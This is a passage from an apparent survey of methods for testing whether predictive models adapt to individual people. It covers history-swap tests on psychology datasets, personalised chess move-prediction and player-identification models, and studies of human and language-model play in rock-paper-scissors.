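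One remedy is to train a separate model on the reduced input, as Xie did. In the setting where simulated players chose by learned payoffs, apart from some random choices, a fine-tuned Llama model scored 0.392 with the payoffs and 0.475 without them. Retention was 0.92 because earlier choices already reflected earlier payoffs. However, retraining measures how much useful information remains in the input, not how much the original model relied on the removed part.

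Xie also replaced each player's payoffs with another player's, without changing the trained model, which keeps the prompt realistic. This raised Llama's NLL only from 0.39 to 0.59, but it raised the NLL of the rule that had generated the choices from 0.36 to 2.42. A model may depend only slightly on information that was decisive for the people it predicts, so a small ablation effect is poor evidence about how they made their choices.

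If removing a participant's earlier choices makes the predictions worse, the model has used something from that session. But because Psych-101 never follows the same person from one experiment to another, no ablation on it can show whether the model used a lasting trait or only the way she happened to approach one task that day. Separating the two requires records of the same people in several tasks, such as those of the 601 participants in *Cross-Centaur* (2026).

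## Swapping one person's history for another's

To test whether a model has learned anything that fits one person better than it fits other people, researchers replace her record with someone else's and measure how much less accurate the model's predictions about her become. This history swap is a more direct test than removing her record, which shows only whether the model uses it. After a swap, the model still receives a complete and realistic record, so the only change is whose record it is.

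### Three runs on the same choices

Researchers take one person's choices and run the model on them three times: with her own earlier record in the input, with another person's record, and with no record. She is the target, and the other person is the donor. The instructions and the choices to predict stay the same. Three differences in average negative log-likelihood (NLL) summarise the result:

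total gain = NLL with no record − NLL with own record

swap cost = NLL with donor's record − NLL with own record

generic gain = NLL with no record − NLL with donor's record

The total gain is the generic gain plus the performance lost when another person's record is swapped in. A generic gain is possible because the model can learn from anyone's record what the task looks like and how people usually respond. The rest of the gain depends on having the right person's record.

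The table applies the test to the rock-paper-scissors player who repeats 80% of her winning moves. It assumes that three-quarters of the other players are of her type and repeat 70% of their winning moves, and that the rest repeat 30%. The figures are NLL per win, after each predictor has seen enough play for its forecast to stabilize.

| Record in the input | Population rule | Predictor that only recognises types | Predictor that learns individual rates |
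|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0.592 | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| Donor of her type | 0.592 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Random donor | 0.592 | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| None | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.592 |

The population rule doesn't use the record, so swapping the record has no effect on it. With a random donor, the other two predictors get worse by similar amounts, 0.127 and 0.153, because a quarter of donors have the opposite habit and their records mislead both predictors. With a donor of her own type, only the predictor that learns individual rates gets worse, by 0.026.

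With a random donor, swapping records also worsens performance by more (0.153) than the right record improves it over no record (0.092). The wrong record is therefore worse than no record, so a large drop after a swap doesn't mean that the right record helps by the same amount.

The record should come from an earlier session. If it ends just before the choice to be predicted, swapping it also replaces the target's last few moves, so even a model that only copies recent moves will predict less accurately. Even with an earlier session, the effect of the swap fades as the model receives more of the target's new choices. Suppose the generalising predictor from the earlier example starts with either her record of 16 repeats in 20 wins or a donor's 14 in 20. Its first forecasts are 0.733 and 0.667, respectively. After she repeats following 16 of another 20 wins, they are 0.760 and 0.720. Researchers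 should therefore separately report how much the swap worsens predictions of early choices.

Researchers should also calculate confidence intervals using people, not individual choices, as the unit, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other and don't count as independent evidence. The usual method is a bootstrap. Researchers draw a new sample of people at random, allowing repeats and keeping each person's choices together, and recalculate the swap cost. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

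When everyone in a survey answers the same questions, researchers can reassign the finished predictions among respondents without rerunning the model, as Ahn and colleagues did in the megastudy. Players in a game face different situations, so researchers have to rerun the model with each donor's record, although with some chess models they can shuffle the players' identities instead.

### The same people in twelve tasks

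If the record and the choices to predict come from different tasks, a model can only benefit from the target's own record if some tendency carries over between them. *Cross-Centaur*, published in October 2026, describes a dataset for testing this, with 601 participants and 12 tasks in four categories:

- **Bandit:** choosing repeatedly among options and learning which ones pay best.
- **Tradeoff:** weighing rewards against risk or delay, for example by choosing between two lotteries.
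- **Structure:** sorting figures, estimating values or picking the odd one out.
- **Social:** deciding how to divide money or how much to contribute to a group.

Each participant completed the three tasks in each of two randomly assigned categories. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on Psych-101 to make a smaller version of Centaur. They then fine-tuned it again on data from about 80% of the new participants to make Cross-Centaur. Each training example contained a participant's record from a source task and a description of a target task. The model had to predict the participant's choices in the target task. In some examples, the two tasks were the same.

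The researchers tested the model on the remaining participants with three prompts. One contained the participant's own source record, one contained another participant's record from the same source task, and one contained only the description of the target task.

| Tasks predicted | Own record | Another person's record | No record | Total gain | Swap cost | Generic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
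| Bandit | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Tradeoff | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.031 |
| Structure | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Social | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.006 |

In structure tasks, another person's record provided three-quarters of the total gain. This may be because answers in these tasks depend heavily on the figures or numbers people see, and any participant's record shows how people respond to them. Another person's record provided a third of the gain in bandit and tradeoff tasks, and only a tenth in social tasks.

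These averages combine very different source tasks. The next table separates the swap costs according to where the record came from.

| Tasks predicted | Record from the same task | Record from another task in the category | Record from another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Tradeoff | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Structure | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Social | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

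*Cross-Centaur* concludes that its model's gains depend on participant-specific behaviour, even when predicting from one category to another. Within a category, swapping in a stranger's record made predictions worse, especially for tradeoff and social tasks, which supports this conclusion. Between categories, however, a stranger's record was almost as good as the participant's own. In bandit tasks, the model did slightly better with no record (0.745) than with the participant's own record from another category (0.754). Cross-Centaur still predicted better between categories than the smaller Centaur, but probably mainly because of its extra training on these tasks. Probes of its internal states, covered in a later section, gave more encouraging results for some pairs of categories.

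The smallest declines in performance from the swap could easily be due to chance. The researchers resampled participants to compare models but didn't report uncertainty intervals for the swap, and each category had only about 60 test participants. The scores also average over the whole target task, during which the model can see the participant's earlier choices. "No record" therefore means no record from the source task, and the effect on the first few choices may be larger than the averages suggest.

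### Training without a history

The generic gains may be too large, because Cross-Centaur always had a source record during training. As with the masked prompts, the model may do worse without one simply because the input is unfamiliar. This problem doesn't affect the measured effect of swapping records, since both prompts in that comparison contain a full record.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured the effect of an unfamiliar prompt in a different setting. Their model sorted news articles into 15 categories, with six earlier articles from the same user as the history. Accuracy with the user's own history was 4.8 percentage points higher than when the history was hidden from the same trained model, but only 2.3 points higher than that of a model trained without any history. More than half of the apparent benefit came from testing the model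 without a history, which it had never learned to handle. A much smaller effect of this kind would eliminate Cross-Centaur's generic gain of 0.006 in social tasks.

The opposite problem can occur when researchers add a history to a model that has never learned to use one. In *HumanDec* (Hou, 2026), a model had to predict which of 16 categories people chose for images, many of them blurred or otherwise degraded, including mistakes such as calling a bear a dog. Adding a history to a model that hadn't learned to use one increased the negative log-likelihood (NLL) for one observer by 0.6435.

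Hou then trained a separate version of the model for each of three conditions. One version received the observer's four previous images and responses, another received the same images with a different observer's responses, and the third received no history. A strength of this design is that the swap changes only the responses. Hou tested all three versions on the same 5,078 choices.

| History | NLL | Accuracy at naming the image |
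|---|---|---|
| Observer's own | 1.4672 | 60.3% |
| None | 1.4773 | 59.8% |
| Another observer's | 1.4815 | 60.6% |

The observer's own history lowered the NLL by 0.0101 compared with no history (95% interval 0.0009 to 0.0195), and by 0.0143 compared with another observer's history (0.0072 to 0.0212). Both intervals exclude zero, but the effect is small. By the earlier calculation, it would take about 210 responses to get 20-to-1 evidence that the observer's own history predicts better than the other observer's. The other observer's history gave a slightly worse score than no history, so there was no sign that adding any person's history improves predictions.

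There was no clear difference in the three secondary measures, which were accuracy, agreement with the observer about which images were easy or hard to name correctly, and agreement on which wrong category was chosen. For each measure, the intervals for both comparisons included zero. The history may have slightly adjusted the model's probabilities without noticeably changing its top choices.

Four trials are also too few to show a lasting trait. Hou notes that the result could reflect stable preferences, momentary changes or the order of the trials. For example, an observer who had stopped paying attention might give several careless answers in a row. The degraded-image test sets had only four to seven observers each, so even an interval calculated over people is weak evidence of how well the result would generalise to others.

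A disadvantage of training separate versions is that two runs can differ by chance. When Romanova and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings, the model's accuracy changed by one percentage point. Hou's intervals account for the choice of observers and images but not for variation between runs. The safest approach is to train each version several times and also swap histories within a single trained model.

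### Choosing the donor

Swapping in a random donor's history can show whether a model uses any information about the individual, including their type. *Cross-Centaur* used other participants as donors without matching them by type, which makes the large drop in performance after the swap in social tasks harder to interpret. In one of these tasks, participants repeatedly chose how to divide money between themselves and a stranger. Most were either fairly generous or mainly concerned with their own payoff. A random donor would often come from the other group, so a model that distinguished only these two types would also perform worse after the swap. Using donors from the same group would show whether the model had learned anything more specific about the person.

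The choice of donor can greatly affect the result of a swap. In a study by Romanova and colleagues, replacing a user's history with a random user's reduced accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. Much of the drop came from the change of topic, since the history of someone who mostly writes about politics provides little help with a sports writer's next article. When the model was given only the category labels of the six earlier articles, without any text, accuracy was still 8.7 points higher with the user's own history than with a random user's.

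The drop in performance was smaller when the donors were more similar to the original user. It fell to 3.6 points with a similar user's history, and to 0.9 with an artificial history assembled from other users' articles to match the categories and general content of the original history. In this case, a test with random donors alone would have greatly exaggerated how much the model used information specific to each individual.

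The model may have done better with a user's own history than with a similar user's partly because it had seen that user during training. Almost all the test users had also appeared in the training data, so the researchers trained new models on half the users and tested them on both halves. For users in the training data, the new models scored 3.2 points higher with the user's own history than with a similar user's (95% interval 0.9 to 5.7). For new users, the difference was only 0.65 points (−1.1 to 2.2). That interval includes zero, so it is unclear whether a new user's own history gave the models any advantage.

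Another of their experiments suggests how prior exposure could produce such a result. The researchers trained a model with the wrong histories, always replacing each user's articles with those of the same similar user. Its accuracy with those histories was 78.9%, almost the same as the 79.4% of a model trained with the correct ones. When they gave the first model the users' own histories instead, its accuracy fell to 76.1%. The model may have used each history to identify the user, although it may also have learned from the similar content. To rule out identification, researchers need to test people who weren't in the training data, as *Cross-Centaur* did.

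Matching can also be too strict. If the donor for the 80% player also repeats 80% of her winning moves, the swap won't make the model's predictions worse, even if the model has learned the player's rate perfectly. Donors should therefore share the target's type and face similar situations, but researchers shouldn't match them on the habit being tested. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, researchers could match players by how often they repeat winning moves in one set of games, then use another set to test what the model has learned about their play after ties.

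*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose records from a user's history to help with tasks such as rating products and writing headlines. It compares a user's own records with records from other users, matched by content, relevance to the current task, length and, where available, time, but never by what the user did. Compared with no history, a user's own records increased the log-probability of the correct output by 0.041 per token, matched records from other users by 0.024, and random users' records by 0.012. Comparable records from other people therefore gave almost 60% of the benefit.

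This comparison covered 87.5% of the records, because Liu and colleagues excluded those without enough close matches. Such exclusions can bias a test against finding adaptation, since unusual people are the hardest to match and have the most individual behaviour to learn. Researchers should report how many people they couldn't match, along with results for everyone using random donors.

It also helps to replace the whole record. When Romanova and colleagues replaced only one or two of the six articles, accuracy changed by at most about half a point, whichever kind of donor they used. A small swap could therefore make a model seem to ignore the user's history when it actually relies on the articles that remain.

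A clear average drop in performance after swapping histories doesn't show which people the model has adapted to. In the same study, the most affected tenth of users seemed to account for 51% of the total effect of a random swap. But each user had only about five test articles, and when the researchers simulated users who all had the same underlying effect, the results were about equally concentrated. The 51% figure therefore doesn't show that the model had learned about only a few people. Identifying the people a model has adapted to requires many more choices from each person.

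### When a model passes but forecasts badly

The swap compares a model's predictions with other predictions from the same model, so a model can pass even if all of its predictions are poor. This can happen when a model overreacts to a person's record. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability of a repeat whenever the record contains mostly repeats, and 5% whenever it contains mostly switches. For the 80% player, its NLL is 0.640 with her own record and averages 1.082 with a random donor's. This increase of 0.442 is almost three times the increase for the predictor that learns her true rate. Yet the population rule, which uses no information about her, predicts her better than the overreacting model does, with an NLL of 0.592.

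The original Qwen3-8B, before any training on human choices, showed a similar pattern in the social tasks of *Cross-Centaur*. Its NLL was 1.756 with the participant's own record and 2.115 with another person's. This increase of 0.359 is more than six times Cross-Centaur's and shows that the original model's forecasts depended on whose record it had. But its NLL was only 1.630 with no record at all, so even the participant's own record made its forecasts worse.

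Liu and colleagues credit a history with being specific to the user only if it also improves on having no history. Otherwise, a harmful history could look useful because other people's histories were even more harmful.

A forecast can meet this rule and still be poor, so a history swap can't replace the comparison with an average forecast. In tradeoff tasks, the smaller Centaur scored 1.580 with the participant's own record, 1.756 with another person's and 1.899 with none, so it met both conditions. But Cross-Centaur scored a better 0.889 without any source record. Using the participant's record didn't make up for Centaur's poorer predictions of how people in general behave in these tasks. The digital twins in the megastudy also passed a random reassignment test but were less accurate than the item mean.

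## Modelling individual chess players beyond their skill level

Every regular chess player has a rating that measures skill, so researchers can easily identify comparable players. On the website Lichess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. A model that has adapted to one player should predict her moves better than a model of players with her rating does. Lichess also publishes move-by-move records of games, and some of its users have played tens of thousands. Each game contains dozens of decisions, many of them in positions the player has never faced before.

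### From rating bands to individual players

Maia, a set of nine neural networks from 2020, predicts the move a person would make, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. Its developers trained each network on players at one rating level, from 1100 to 1900, so each network models a type of player that the researchers chose in advance. Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine networks with one, which improved accuracy by nearly two percentage points according to *Otter* (2026). *Playing Dumb* (2026) reports that the single network has 11 rating categories, each with its own learned list of numbers that adjusts the predictions (a later section looks at how the network represents skill internally). *Chessformer* (2026) introduced the latest version, Maia-3, which was trained on Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025.

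The usual score for these models is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model predicts the player's move. This accuracy can't get close to 100%, because the same person may play different moves in the same position.

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) modelled individual players instead of rating bands. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Maia for each of 400 players and tested each copy on games they had held back, ignoring the first ten plies (five moves by each player). The personal models were on average 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best rating-band model for each player. That is close to the gap between Maia and ordinary chess engines, which don't try to imitate people.

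The gain depended heavily on how much a person had played:

| Games played | Nearest rating-band model | Personal model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the network overfitted the small sample. It started to help at 5,000 games. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that playing that many takes about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done so.

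### Style vectors and learning from a few games

Fine-tuning a whole network for each person also takes a lot of computation. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) trained one network for 47,864 players and gave each player a style vector, a list of 256 numbers. The network contains 32 sets of small adjustments that all players share, and the style vector controls how much of each set to apply. To add a new player, researchers leave the network unchanged and fit only the 256 numbers. The accuracy of its predictions was within about one percentage point of that of separately fine-tuned models, with roughly 1% of the computation per player.

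Style vectors raised average accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%. This gain looks similar to the earlier one, but the baseline was easier to beat because the starting network predicted moves from the board alone, without the player's rating. Some of the 4.6 points may therefore come from learning how strong each player is. The vectors contain information about strength. When Omi and colleagues gradually shifted weaker players' vectors towards those of stronger players, the simulated players won more and more of their games.

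The vectors also appear to describe something lasting about each player. Omi and colleagues split the games of 50 players into separate subsets, covering a wide range of dates, opponents and playing sessions, and fitted a new vector to each subset. Vectors from the same player were far more similar to each other than to those of other players. The psychology records discussed earlier couldn't provide this kind of evidence because they cover only single sessions.

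Maia4All, Tang and colleagues' system, needs only about 20 games to model a player. They first fine-tuned Maia-2 on "prototype" players, who had long records and together covered all rating levels. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes who play most similarly and averages their vectors. The system then adjusts this average to fit the new player's moves. The table shows its accuracy on players who were not prototypes.

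| Method | 20 games | 50 games | 200 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, rating only | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Maia-2 with a fitted player vector | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Maia4All, starting from the player's rating | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 53.1% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar players | 53.2% | 53.3% | 53.5% | 53.7% |

Starting from similar players is a finer form of type recognition, with the prototypes as the types, but it explains only part of the accuracy. With 20 games from a player, the average of the prototypes' vectors gave 51.7% accuracy before any adjustment, and fitting it to her own moves added the other 1.5 points. To find out how much of that gain is specific to her, researchers could fit the vector to 20 games by someone else with the same rating and similar prototypes.

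*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), which builds on Maia-3, measures more directly what a player's identity adds. The underlying model already receives both players' ratings, and Carlson compared its predictions for the same decisions when it used a player's own vector and when it used a generic one. For players rated above 2500, the personal vector reduced negative log-likelihood (NLL) by only 0.41%. Among weaker players, the reduction grew from 0.28% at ratings of 2250 to 2500 to 1.39% at 1000 to 1250. Carlson suggests that weaker players choose from a wider range of reasonable moves, which leaves more room for individual habits. For players the system had never seen, a personal vector began to improve predictions after about 60 decisions, or two games.

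Even these small gains may partly reflect skill. Carlson found that players' vectors explained 12% of the variation in ratings among club players and 16% among those rated above 2500. Starting from prototype players, as Maia4All does, removed the early period in which a personal vector makes predictions worse, but it quadrupled this leakage of rating information.

### Recognising players by their openings

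If a model has captured something individual about a player, it should help identify that player from a set of games. This task is called behavioural stylometry, after the study of authorship from writing style. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 personal models on 100 games by one player and named the person whose model made the most correct predictions. They were right 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 95% when they excluded the first ten plies of each game, and to 55% when they excluded the first 30.

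The decline points to a confound, which is that many players memorise a small set of openings and repeat them for years. The first few moves can therefore reveal who is playing without revealing how that person makes decisions. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how large this effect is. They trained a network to turn a player's games into a vector, so that games by the same person end up close together. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that recorded only the player's first five moves in each game. Both methods then had to identify 578 players, none of them seen in the network's training, from among 2,844 candidates, using 100 known games by each candidate and 100 anonymous games by each player to be identified.

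| Part of the game available | Simple record of five moves | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole game | 92.9% | 97.9% |
| Move 15 onwards | 24.4% | 86.0% |

A record of five opening moves is enough to identify more than 90% of players, so a system that recognises people from complete games may have learned little about them beyond their openings. The network's 86% accuracy without the opening is much better evidence of individual style. Differences in skill don't explain this result, because the network identified 92.6% of players when all the candidates had ratings close to 1900. However, having fewer candidates also makes the task easier.

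Dropping the opening moves doesn't completely remove the opening's influence, because the position at move 15 depends on how the game began. The vectors this network produced from move 15 onwards still grouped players by their favourite first move. The same problem weakens a conclusion in *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026). Frisoni and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a small language model, each on the games of one grandmaster (the highest title in chess). Each copy gave its own grandmaster's moves a higher probability than those of the other nine, most clearly in the opening but also in the middlegame and endgame. Frisoni and colleagues argue that memorised openings can't explain an advantage that lasts so long. Memorised moves can't be the whole explanation, but players with different openings also reach different kinds of middlegame, so the later advantage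 may still partly reflect their openings.

A stricter remedy is to test the model on positions that never occurred in the player's training games. In the study of 400 players, fewer than 10% of test positions had occurred in those games by ply 20, and only 0.02% by ply 30. The personal models still beat the rating-band models by a clear margin at every stage of the game. When the researchers identified players from their blunders alone, defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points, accuracy rose slightly from 98.3% to 98.9%. Players are unlikely to have memorised many of their blunders, so this suggests that the models had learned how individuals go wrong.

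Swapping the personal models of players who share both a rating and an opening repertoire would be a stricter test still.

### Famous players and prior exposure

Databases contain thousands of games by leading players, so a model may have learned from a champion's games before anyone tries to personalise it. Maia models don't receive players' names, but they could still have memorised what a champion played in a familiar position. The grandmaster models in *Mixture of Masters* started from a model trained on Lichess games, and some of the grandmasters' games also came from Lichess. Some of the test games could therefore have been in the original training data.

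The simplest remedy is to test the model on players who are absent from its training data. In the stylometry study, the network identified 86.0% of such players and 85.3% of those whose other games were in its training data, so prior exposure gave no visible advantage. Another remedy is to use recent players, since someone who first joined Lichess in August 2025 can't be in Maia-3's training data. Researchers who want to study established grandmasters can't use either option, so they need to control the model's training data from the beginning.

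*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) models eight elite players individually, including Magnus Carlsen, Fabiano Caruana and Wesley So. Hanna trained a base model from scratch on Lichess games, leaving out every account known to belong to one of the eight, then trained it further on professional games in which none of them played. The base model therefore learned how elite players behave in general but had almost no chance to learn about these eight, unless one of them had an unidentified account.

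Hanna then personalised the model using only the eight players' games against other opponents, and held out all 1,609 games the eight had played against each other. The held-out games covered all 28 possible pairs, with 25 to 131 games per pair. This tested whether models of two players would play each other as the real players did, even without training on any games between them.

There were two ways of personalising the model, and in both the base model itself stayed unchanged:

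- **Replacing the rating:** the base model normally receives 128 numbers that represent the player's rating. Hanna replaced them with 128 numbers fitted to the individual.
- **Re-ranking moves:** the base model proposes its five most probable moves, and a second network raises or lowers the probability of each one to suit the player's style. The real player's move was among the five in 95% of positions.

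Hanna first checked the models on held-out games against outsiders. Under both methods, each player's own vector predicted his moves better than any of the other seven vectors did, but the differences were small. When Hanna replaced the rating, a player's own vector lowered the NLL by 0.0068 nats per move compared with the generic model, and by 0.0044 compared with the average of the other players' vectors. The wrong player's vector therefore gave about a third of the gain on average. At 0.0044 nats per move, 20-to-1 evidence for the right player over a typical wrong one requires nearly 700 moves. These figures may slightly overstate the differences, because Hanna used the same held-out games to decide when to stop training.

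### Matching 40,320 sets of identities

For the main test, Hanna had the models of each pair play 10,000 games and compared these with the pair's real games in two respects: how often each player won or drew, and how often each family of openings occurred, such as the Sicilian Defence. The measure was total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) is the share of simulated games with result or opening x, and Q(x) is the share of real games with x. If a pair played the Sicilian in 50% of their real games and their models played it in 70% of the simulated ones, with one other opening making up the rest, the distance would be ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means no result or opening appears in both sets of games.

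A smaller distance for personalised models doesn't show that the identities matter, because any elite player's vector might help. Hanna therefore reassigned the eight identities in every possible way, so that Carlsen's model might stand in for Caruana, Caruana's for So, and so on. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 assignments, and only one is completely correct. If the identities made no difference, the correct assignment would be equally likely to finish in any place from first to last. The probability that it would finish in place r or better by luck is then

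p = r / 40,320

The last column of the table applies this formula to Hanna's ranks.

| Method | Compared on | Distance, generic models | Distance, correct identities | Average distance, all assignments | Rank of correct assignment | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking moves | Openings | 0.555 | 0.437 | 0.580 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Re-ranking moves | Results | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.164 | 8,096 | 0.20 |
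| Replacing the rating | Openings | 0.554 | 0.537 | 0.546 | 1,789 | 0.044 |
| Replacing the rating | Results | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.156 | 143 | 0.004 |

When Hanna re-ranked moves, the correct assignment of identities matched the players' real openings better than any of the other 40,319 assignments. This is very strong evidence that the models had learned something about the individuals, and neither prior exposure nor general elite play can easily explain it. For game results, however, the correct assignment ranked only 8,096th, and about one random assignment in five would do at least as well. The models had learned which openings each player tends to reach, but there was no clear sign that they had learned what makes one player beat another.

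Replacing the rating had nearly the opposite effect. The match in results was significant, but on average more than half of the improvement over the generic models remained when identities were shuffled. One possible reason is that these vectors replaced a rating and so encoded each player's strength more precisely. The p-value of 0.044 for openings is weak evidence, because four independent comparisons would produce at least one value that low by chance about one time in six.

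Hanna also tried combining the two methods. The combination again ranked first for openings, and it ranked 1,625th for results (p = 0.04). Because Hanna tried it only after seeing the earlier findings, it needs testing on new games.

A p-value measures how surprising a match would be if identities didn't matter, not how close the match is. Even the best opening distance, 0.437, is far from zero. Part of that distance comes from the small number of real games. If a pair has played only 25 games, their record will differ from a perfect model's 10,000 games by chance alone. To estimate this effect, Hanna treated each set of simulated games as the truth, drew small samples matching the number of real games, and measured how far the samples were from the full set. The average distance for openings was 0.381 with the generic models and 0.319 with the re-ranked ones.

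The re-ranked models' openings are evidently easier to estimate from a small sample, perhaps because they are less varied. This difference of 0.062 is about half the improvement from 0.555 to 0.437, so the improvement may overstate how much closer the models came to the real players. The correct assignment's first place among 40,320 is less vulnerable to this problem. Every assignment uses the same 28 sets of simulated games and only matches them with different pairs, so less varied openings give the correct one no general advantage. But small samples make real effects harder to detect, and the models may capture more about results than a rank of 8,096 suggests.

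The simulation also left out human behaviour that affects results, such as resigning or agreeing to a draw. A chess engine steered the players' models away from bad moves, and Hanna found on separate games that this made the models less distinct from each other.

### Why recognising a player is easier than playing like one

A model can identify a player almost perfectly while getting nearly half of her moves wrong. Suppose her own model predicts 55% of her moves and every other player's model predicts 50%, which is roughly what McIlroy-Young and colleagues found. Over 100 games of 30 moves each, her own model should predict about 1,650 of her 3,000 moves and each of the others about 1,500. If all the predictions are independent, the gap of 150 has a standard deviation of about 39, so any one other player's model would predict more of her moves than her own does only about once in 20,000 attempts.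 With 399 other players, at least one of their models would do so about 2% of the time, so identification would succeed about 98% of the time.

Identifying a player is easier than predicting their moves, because identification combines many weak clues and only has to choose from a list. Move prediction has to get a single decision right, often among several reasonable options, and no later evidence can correct a mistake. Tang and colleagues relied on this difference when they designed Maia4All, which first finds prototypes similar to the player. With about 20 games, their matching network picked the right player from 1,100 candidates 89% of the time, while the same amount of data improved move prediction by less than two percentage points.

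A model can identify players well without being able to predict their moves. The network from the stylometry study can't play chess because it outputs a vector, not a move. When tested on the same 400 players, using only play from move 15 onwards, it identified 95.3% of them, while the personal models that do predict moves identified 55.2%.

A model can also improve on one measure of imitation while getting worse on another. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, fitted Maia-2 vectors to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%, and it fell slightly for three of the players. They then let the models search ahead before choosing a move. This cut accuracy to 26.3% but made the models more like the players on the paper's measure of style, the Jensen–Shannon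 divergence, which fell from an average of 0.141 to 0.101. The divergence compares the overall mix of moves, and is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for completely different ones.

A model could match a player's mix of moves and still choose the wrong moment for each one. Sogliuzzo and colleagues also warn that searching ahead may have smoothed out the mix without capturing the player's style, and that some differences between players reflect their eras. The searching models were an average distance of 0.101 from the players they imitated, and two different players in the data could be as close as that. Games by the same player differed by only 0.046 on average. Each model was compared only with its own player, so the improvement doesn't show that Fischer's model became more like Fischer than like Kasparov.

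## Testing adaptation during live play and conversation

The chess models learned from finished games, so their predictions could not change what the players did. In live play, a system's moves affect its opponent. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program learns that a player plays scissors after a tie, and starts answering with rock. After losing a few of these rounds, she will probably stop, and the program's win rate will fall because it had learned her habit correctly. A high win rate can also mislead, because it may come from habits that many people share.

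### Habits that many people share

Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, had 31 people play 225 rounds each against a computer that chose at random. They played rock in 35.6% of rounds, and paper and scissors in 32.2% each. This preference was too small to be statistically significant, but earlier experiments had found almost the same figures. After a loss or a tie, participants tended to change their move. Those who had lost with rock leaned towards scissors, which rock beats, while those who had tied with rock leaned towards paper, which beats it. There was only a slight, non-significant tendency to repeat a winning move. (The rate of 60% in the earlier examples was invented.)

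A program can exploit these averages without keeping any record of its opponent, for example by playing paper every time. Against someone who chose each move independently with these frequencies, it would be ahead after 300 rounds about three times in four. *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors* (Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) recorded 62 people playing 480 games each in pairs. The most common move was rock for 51.6% of them, paper for 33.9% and scissors for 14.5%. Playing paper every time would therefore have won more games than it lost against the recorded moves of at least half the players.

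Real opponents would soon notice a program that only played paper, but they might not notice one that used players' common habits after losses and ties. If a player loses with rock, the program predicts scissors and plays rock. If she ties with rock, it predicts paper and plays scissors. Because its moves depend on hers, she may feel that it has adapted to her, but it would respond the same way to anyone.

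Such a program would do badly against the many people who don't share these habits. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, which used opponents that nobody could exploit, unbiased players were about as common as players who stayed after wins and shifted after losses or ties. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes that studies disagree even about the preference for rock. Some habits also change with the stakes. When Forder and Dyson (2016) changed the value of winning and losing in *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies*, people repeated winning moves more often, but their tendency to shift after a loss stayed the same.

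Individual players still have patterns that can be learned. Moerel and colleagues could predict most of their players better than chance with a Markov chain, which estimates the next move from the previous few. The players apparently couldn't predict their opponents this way. Recordings of their brain activity contained no detectable information about the opponent's move before they saw it.

### Programs that describe how people and models play

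In the 2026 rock-paper-scissors study mentioned at the start, Wang and colleagues compared how people and language models track an opponent. Each of 411 people played 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Some bots followed a fixed rule, while others looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered the move they predicted. The researchers then had four language models play 20 games against each bot, with instructions based on those given to people.

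Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often against the rule-following bots than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates. The smaller GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on. Nobody did much better than chance against the bot with the most complicated rule.

To describe these differences, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The programs had to predict a player's next move from the earlier rounds. The researchers scored them on accuracy and simplicity, then picked the simplest program that was almost as accurate as the most accurate one. They did this once for people as a group and once for each model.

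The programs differed most in how they recorded the opponent's behaviour. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models counted how often each move followed each previous move, which takes nine counts instead of three. GPT 5.1's program used a table of 27 counts. Against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, three counts are useless because they are all about equal, but nine counts quickly show that paper follows rock.

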